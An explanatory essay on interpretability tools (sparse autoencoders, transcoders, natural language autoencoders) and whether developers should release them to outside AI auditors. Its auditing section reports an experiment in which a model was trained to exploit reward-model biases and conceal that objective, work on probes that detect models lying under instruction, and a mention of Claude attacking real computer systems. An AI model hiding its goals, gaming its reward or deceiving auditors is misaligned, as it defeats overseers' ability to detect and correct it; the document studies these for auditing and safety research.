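# Should AI developers release interpretability tools so that outside auditors can inspect their models?

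## What would a developer be releasing?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Developers of large language models, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have built tools that translate some of those numbers into concepts and steps a person can follow. External auditors, who are people or organisations that independently test a model or check the developer's claims about it, usually lack such tools. Most of them send text to a model and study its replies, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A developer with interpretability tools can partly explain how its own model works. Outsiders would like to use those tools too, and the developer has to decide whether to let them.

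The decision whether to release these tools has become more urgent as models have improved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone who relies on the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by working more on monitors that inspect a model's internal state directly. Auditors who see only text have the same problem but lack these monitors.

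### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result. Each block adds its output to the list. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries, and inspecting them one at a time reveals little.

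The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), superposition arises because a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many units. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning certain proportions among the activation values. A direction that tends to stand for one recognisable concept is called a feature.

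A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two lines:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies x by the matrix W_enc and adds the constants b_enc, which gives one score for each of M features, where M is far larger than n. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, for example by keeping only the few highest or by removing every score below a learned threshold. The result is f, a list of which features fired and how strongly. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by the strength of its feature, sums the results, and adds the constants b_dec to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, which together form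 the dictionary.

Training adjusts the matrices so as to keep this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is λ times the number of non-zero entries in f. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million directions, with targets of 10 to 150 active features at a time.

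For example, suppose an activation has two entries, x = (1.3, 1.6), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, the constants are zero, and only the highest-scoring feature can fire. The direction (1, 0) scores 1.3, (0, 1) scores 1.6, and (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. The third score is the highest, so f = (0, 0, 2.06), and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648). The reconstruction error is the difference between x and this output, (0.064, −0.048). Its squared length is 0.0064, about 0.15% of the squared length of x, which is 4.25. If the third feature tends to fire on passages about contract law, a reader can interpret the activation as "contract law, at strength 2.06", whereas its two original entries meant nothing to them.

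Two active features, 1.3 of (1, 0) and 1.6 of (0, 1), would have rebuilt x perfectly. The single feature gives a lower training loss whenever λ exceeds 0.0064, because the penalty for a second active feature is then larger than the error it removes. So the reading depends in part on a penalty that the developer picked. This is one reason for caution about the word "feature". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned directions "latents" instead, to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model itself may use.

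### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. Transcoders address that gap. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can serve as a readable stand-in for that block.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain what this buys. To trace how an SAE feature before an MLP block affects an SAE feature after it, a researcher has to go through a great many neurons (the block's individual units), and the answer holds only for the text under study. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is a simple product:

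(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The left factor changes with the text, but the right factor, a dot product, is fixed once training ends. If the earlier feature fires at 2.06 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.03 to the later feature's score. On a text where the earlier feature doesn't fire, it adds nothing, though the dot product is still 0.5. Transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each from the same layer of a small model, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

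An MLP block's computation is partly close to linear, and a sparse set of features is poorly suited to approximating a linear map. A skip transcoder therefore adds a direct path from input to output, a term W_skip x, so the features only have to model the rest. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured the gain by replacing the model's own activations with each tool's output as the model ran. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 1.6% and the skip transcoder raised it by 0.53%. However, the skip path carries information that no feature describes, so someone who inspects only the features will miss it. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the skip path to later work.

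Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with up to 30 million features for Haiku. They then used them to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.

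The researchers first replace every MLP block with its transcoder imitation. The best version of this "replacement model" for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, after the researchers had removed the easiest ones. For the single prompt under study, they therefore add back what the transcoders miss as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The numbers now match the original model's exactly, and every direct effect between features is linear, so an edge in the graph is again an activation times a fixed weight. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then groups and names the remaining nodes.

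One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for writing each word's initial in the right position, and these feed a feature for writing "DAG". To check the graph, the researchers reversed the features for each word in the original model, and the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by steering attention, which the method takes as given. Error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to capture, have no incoming edges either, so the graph does not show what caused them.

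### Who labels the features

Training produces numbered columns without names. A feature label is a short description that a person, or more often a language model, attaches to a column afterwards. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries for open models, feature 15291 at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini generated that label.

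People cannot label features by hand at scale, because a dictionary may hold millions of them, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect passages that activate a feature, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To compare SAEs with transcoders, Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens and showed the labelling model 40 passages per feature, with both strong and weak activations. They then gave the label to a scoring model and asked it to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. On Gemma 2 2B, the scoring model was right about 76% of the time for SAE features and 80% for skip transcoder features, compared with 50% for guessing. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of labelling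 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way at between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the labelling model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

The reliability of the labels is less settled. EleutherAI found machine explanations similar to human ones. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, perhaps because they needed the labels to cover more. For the abstract features in a model's middle layers, they considered the output a feature promotes and the features it connects to, as well as the passages that activate it. A label based only on passages can miss the effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and one about a password cracker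 called John the Ripper. The neuron's machine-written label, which covers only what makes it fire, doesn't mention the name. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling goes wrong, points out that SAE features have no ground-truth explanation, and that the metrics researchers use instead can give conflicting results for the same label.

### What an auditor can see

Besides dictionaries and transcoders, developers use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to detect one property, such as lying. They also use steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations while it runs. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, pairs a model that describes an activation in words with one that rebuilds the activation from the description. All of these tools work on activations, so an auditor can use them only with a level of access that includes access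 to activations.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the standard definitions. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some limited internal information. White-box access opens the whole system, including activations and weights (the numbers set during training), and lets the auditor retrain the model. The paper also defines an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any procedure on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. Under this scheme, that is the minimum access an auditor needs for interpretability work that traces a model's internal mechanisms.

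Others draw the lines differently, and they differ just where interpretability tools need a clear answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the viewing of activations as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for full access to view and change them. The grey-box examples that Brundage and colleagues give are written reasoning, internal logs and the raw scores behind each output token, with no mention of activations. An auditor whose contract promises "grey-box access" may or may not be able to run an SAE. It is safer to go by what each task requires:

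| Task | What the auditor needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Read features with an SAE, or run a probe | Activations at the layer the tool was built for |
| Steer the model | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Draw an attribution graph | Activations throughout the model, its attention patterns, and a backward pass through its weights |
| Label the features of a dictionary | Activations on millions of tokens of text |
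| Train a new dictionary | Activations on billions of tokens of text |

### Three kinds of release

"Releasing interpretability tools" can mean three things, which differ a good deal in what they give an auditor.

A developer can release its method and code: the papers, training recipes and software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced one such release, *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws attribution graphs. It works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The library starts from "a model with pre-trained transcoders", so a user needs both the model and the transcoders to trace anything.

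A developer can also release trained dictionaries and transcoders for open-weight models, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope. The parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can carry out every step of an inspection: run the model, record its activations, feed them to the dictionary, check the labels and test a hypothesis by steering. The findings are about that open-weight model. They may suggest what to look for in a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's service, but they don't establish what is in it.

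The remaining option is to release trained tools for the developer's own closed models, such as the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. By themselves, these tools are of little use to an auditor of commercial AI, even though they seem to be what such an auditor would most want.

Suppose the developer of the toy model above publishes its three-direction dictionary, labels included, and an auditor downloads it. The auditor can question the model through the chat service but receives only text. To find out whether the contract-law feature fired, the auditor has to compute W_enc x, and the activations x = (1.3, 1.6) never left the developer's servers. Another model's activations are no substitute, because that model may represent contract law along a different direction. If that direction is (0.8, −0.6), the feature's score on it is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8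 × 0.6 = 0, so the feature doesn't fire on text about contract law. Closely related models are a partial exception. McDougall and colleagues built the dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base versions' dictionaries a little further, which works because the two versions share most of their directions. But an auditor of a closed model rarely has access to a close relative of it.

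An auditor might still learn something from the labels in the download, which would list concepts that the developer's tool had found. An entry about concealing mistakes, for example, might be informative even though the auditor couldn't tell when the feature fires or whether its label is right. A transcoder would offer a bit more, since the fixed connections between its features follow largely from its own weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading such connections directly and ran into interference. Features that never fire together on real text can still have large weights between them, and many of the strongest connections they found made no sense. They reduced the interference by using statistics on which features fire together, but those statistics come from activations.

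Releasing a tool and granting access are therefore separate decisions. A developer can publish a dictionary and withhold the activations. It can give an auditor activations through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's machines, as Charnock and colleagues discuss, and leave the auditor to find or train a tool. Or it can run its own SAE and share only f, the list of features that fired. The auditor would then learn about the model's internals without receiving the dictionary or the raw activations, but would have to trust the developer's report.

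In 2026 several researchers argued that the dictionary is less necessary than the field had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own MLP neurons describe its computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study networks directly without untangling them first. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times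 as many as the smallest, which is a lot for a person to read even if each neuron is clear. Trained tools also do better at some tasks. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Still, neurons come with the model and need no training, so to the extent that they are good enough, an auditor needs the developer's dictionary less but needs the model's activations just as much.

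## What have developers released so far?

Since 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team have published interpretability tools that anyone can download. The trained tools in these releases all work on open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic have used the same methods on their closed models, but they haven't published the tools they trained for GPT-4 or Claude.

### 2024: GPT-2 and Gemma 2

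In spring 2024, Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, as Willison notes in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. OpenAI followed with similar work on GPT-4 a few weeks later, on 6 June.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for GPT-4 and for GPT-2 small, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. The largest GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million features. They took activations from a single layer of each model, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it specialised in predicting the next token.

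OpenAI released the training code and the GPT-2 small dictionaries, but not the GPT-4 dictionary. The code repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), says the aim was to make it easier for other researchers to train autoencoders at scale, but doesn't explain why the GPT-4 dictionary stayed private.

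OpenAI also put a feature viewer online, which is the closest of these releases to a tool for a closed production model. It covers the 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary and the GPT-2 ones, and shows text passages that activate each feature. One GPT-4 feature, for example, activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. An auditor could browse the viewer to see the kinds of concepts OpenAI had found, but couldn't test a feature on new text. OpenAI warned that many features had no clear pattern and that it lacked good ways to check its interpretations.

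Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues gave two reasons for the release. Training a full set of SAEs cost too much for most researchers outside industry, and much of the earlier work on modern models had used proprietary ones, which made it harder for others to build on. In the announcement, they also said they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

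Gemma Scope covers far more layers than the single one OpenAI covered. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the 2B and 9B models (2 and 9 billion parameters), with separate SAEs for the attention block's output, the MLP block's output, and the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that both blocks add to. They also covered three layers of the 27B model. The release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many features fire at once. It also includes one set of transcoders, for the 2B model. With tools at every layer, a researcher can follow a concept through the model instead of seeing it at one point.

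Most of these SAEs are for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Only the 9B model had SAEs for its chat version, and those covered three layers. That limits their use in auditing, since most people use chat versions. The SAEs' licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use and adapt them, including commercially, if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have their own licence, so an auditor who uses the SAEs with the models has to comply with both licences.

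### 2025: circuit tracing and Gemma 3

Anthropic's main release of 2025 was a method rather than a set of trained tools. On 29 May, the company released *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. Ameisen and colleagues had published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku two months earlier. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme built the library, and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, made a web interface for it. Anthropic wanted to make it easier for other researchers to study what happens inside language models, and cited chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. The company did not name a licence in its announcement.

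Anthropic did not include the transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *circuit-tracer*. The library let outsiders apply Anthropic's method to Google's Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope. Contributors have since added support for Qwen3 models of up to 14B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Gemma 3 models of up to 27B, but the library still supports only open-weight models. Its main tutorial runs on free cloud hardware.

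Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer, but the largest dictionaries cover only four layers of each model, so users get the finest detail only at those layers. They also built crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0. Google DeepMind believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

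The SAEs and transcoders from McDougall and colleagues now also cover every layer of the chat versions, which is the main improvement for auditors. Chat coverage matters because refusals, and the jailbreaks that get around them, involve assistant behavior that a base model may represent poorly or not at all. To adapt the tools to chat, the researchers took users' prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models write the replies.

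Gemma Scope 2 was also the first of these releases whose announcement mentioned auditing. McDougall and colleagues hoped that researchers would use it to "better audit and debug AI agents", and to develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. However, someone auditing Google's main commercial products would need to inspect Gemini, a closed model that the suite does not cover. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) wrongly described the suite as tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models". None of the four developers has published trained tools for a closed production model.

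### 2026: Qwen-Scope and natural language autoencoders

In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, which has 14 groups of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for seven open-weight models, three from the Qwen3 series and four from Qwen3.5. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a separate SAE for the residual stream at every layer, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features. Only the 27B model's SAEs come from its chat-tuned version. The 30B and 35B models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

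The Qwen team had different priorities from the other developers. It wrote that interpretability should help people control, audit and improve models, but it mostly demonstrated uses for developers. One use was to reduce endlessly repetitive replies. A model rarely produces these during reinforcement learning, so training has few examples to correct. The team amplified the features linked to repetition to make the model produce more of these replies, then trained it against them. In another case, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

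One demonstrated use of Qwen-Scope, comparing benchmarks, is closer to an auditor's work. The team recorded which features activate on each question in a benchmark and compared the results across benchmarks. If two benchmarks activate mostly the same features, they probably test much the same abilities, and a tester may be able to drop one. Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope as open source but named no licence in the announcement.

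Anthropic published its work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on 7 May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) evaluates the method on three closed models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. It released the training code and trained NLAs for open models. The company said in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it wanted to support further development and give other researchers hands-on experience.

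The download page, *NLA Models* by kitft, lists four pairs, each for one layer of one model: layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, layer 32 of Gemma 3 12B, layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. The describing half of the Qwen pair has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to kitft's page for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. People who lack the hardware to run the Gemma 27B and Llama 70B pairs can use them for free through Neuronpedia, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). The default limit is 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request. A developer could in principle offer a similar service for a closed model, since users receive descriptions without handling the weights.

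A developer can publish an SAE without publishing the model it explains, but can hardly do the same with an NLA. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model, and training then adjusts them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the describing half has 71 billion parameters, and the rebuilding half, which keeps only the layers up to the one it explains, has 47 billion. Publishing an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore come close to publishing Claude Opus 4.6.

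Outsiders can find it hard to check even the behaviour that such a tool explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that stated a reward for even numbers and then asked for a random odd one. The model answered 42. This result depended on small details of the prompt and on the sampling settings, and the researchers found that it did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. An outsider trying to test their explanation would not have the model's activations and probably could not reproduce the answer.

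Anthropic did the same in July with the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, this method finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later, so a researcher can read an activation as a list of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports results on Claude. The company released code for the method, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, and the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings, also on an open-weight model.

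### The gap between open and closed models

The table sets out the six main releases. The last column gives closed models that the developer studied with the same method.

| Release | Open-weight models covered | Layers | Licence | Closed models studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAEs, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | One in the paper's experiments | MIT | GPT-4 |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | CC-BY-4.0 | – |
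| *circuit-tracer*, May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at launch | All | Not named in the announcement | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | CC-BY-4.0 | – |
| Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B | All | Not named in the announcement | – |
| NLAs, May 2026 | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | One per model | Apache 2.0 for the Qwen describing model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |

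Google DeepMind and the Qwen team built and published interpretability tools for their own open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic did much of their research on closed models, then published trained tools for other models. OpenAI's tools were for a five-year-old model of its own, and Anthropic's were for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

Lieberum and colleagues gave a good scientific reason to publish tools for open models, which is that other researchers can build on the work. Those researchers could have done little with a GPT-4 dictionary without GPT-4's activations. So the pattern is not in itself evidence that developers have something to hide. But it means that outsiders can examine the models that are already the most open to scrutiny, and depend on what developers report about the closed ones.

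Neuronpedia hosts tools from many groups, so its catalogue is a rough check on whether anyone has released tools for a closed production model. It lists 40 models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none is a closed production model. The catalogue also includes tools from outsiders that fill gaps left by developers. Google's documentation for the suites by Lieberum and colleagues stops at Gemma 3, but David Chanin, an independent contributor, has trained SAEs for Gemma 4. Andy Arditi has trained them for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two of Meta's models. Outsiders cannot train SAEs for Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4.

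In November 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an atlas of neurons alongside *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), and Neuronpedia added two sets of directions for GPT-2 small. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on the company's own closed models. Lindsey reports that the team investigates why Claude has misbehaved, including when it attacked real computer systems, and that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Outsiders can read the team's conclusions but can't repeat the analysis with the tools published so far.

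The releases are thus a precedent for research on open models, but not for outside inspection of closed production models. Developers have repeatedly given away expensive tools under permissive licences and let anyone use them without an agreement or vetting. But none of the four developers has published a trained dictionary, transcoder or NLA for a closed production model, and none cited outside inspection of its commercial models as a reason for release in its announcements.

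Auditors also cannot assume that tools that work well on the open models would work as well on the closed ones. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of its 16-million-feature dictionary, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

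## Does seeing inside a model help auditors find problems?

Most of the evidence comes from auditing games, experiments in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known one in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of their four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read the replies, did not.

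### Weights or training data?

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the separate model that rates its replies during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, Marks and colleagues first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing. To win, an auditor had to work out that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

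The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. Later experiments suggest that access to the training data explains much of the winning teams' success. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools helped in this game because they let the auditor trace the model's odd behaviour back to the data that caused it.

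The evidence on SAEs comes mostly from replays of the game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent replaced the human teams, since it can start each game without knowing the answer. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated both figures. Data search and interpretability were both key to winning, but the agents failed when the SAE's own training data didn't include the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE in this game may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which an auditor who has the training data can do directly.

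### The argument for internal access

A year before the game, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need white-box access to weights and activations as well as "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and internal test results.

An auditor who sends queries can show that a failure exists by producing it. But a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so a run of good replies doesn't show that the failure is absent. The auditor's choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions isn't reliable either, because language models tend to give explanations that don't match how they made those decisions.

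Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor who sees only text can only collect replies and look for pandering, but access to the model's internal activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adjusting its replies to the user's politics. That is better evidence than a collection of neutral replies, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may be too weak to find the information. If a classifier does succeed, the auditor still has to check whether the model uses that information.

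An auditor with white-box access to a model's weights can also test it without a dictionary of features. The auditor can compute which changes to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful reply, or retrain the model a little to see whether safety training left a dangerous ability in place.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system behaves, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They then ask when an auditor needs deeper access.

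### How much access each task needs

Cen returned to that question two years later. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied three resources: the probe's access to the model, the number of queries, and the number of parameters in the probe. At the lowest level of access, they gave the probe only the model's output. They then added the raw scores behind the output, followed by the hidden layers (the activations), starting with the layer closest to the output. The results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because other methods might do better with the same resources.

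The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average f(x) for group 1 − average f(x) for group 0|

If a model approves 70% of applicants in one group and 55% in the other, the gap, Δ, is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and measured the error in the probe's estimates of those gaps. Internal access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough of them already has the information needed to estimate it.

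The second task was to catch a developer that cheats. The auditor sends one input, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. If two manipulated responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the manipulated response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

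The probe scored about 0.50 when it saw only predictions, however much data or compute it had. A bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. Averaged over the data and compute budgets, access to the raw score added 0.08 and access to the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. For this task, then, testing cannot replace internal access. However, the models were tiny, with three hidden layers and five input values.

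The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

Giving the probe access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised its AUROC by about 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data didn't quite make up for missing activations. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers reached 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer reached 0.92. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. The benefit also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78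 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. A rule that set the level of access based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where the model picks a different answer under similar pressure, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.49, no better than chance. More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor looking for a kind of lie with no collected examples should therefore expect results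 closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

### Describing activations in words

A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it is meant to detect, and an auditor searching for an unknown problem has none. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need them. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, the describing model receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's usual list of numbers with the activation, h. The describing model then writes a few short passages, z. The rebuilding model reads only z and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training tries to make this error small:

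average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The rebuilding model learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The describing model affects the error only through the text it writes, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a more accurate ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study, and without further training, a copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

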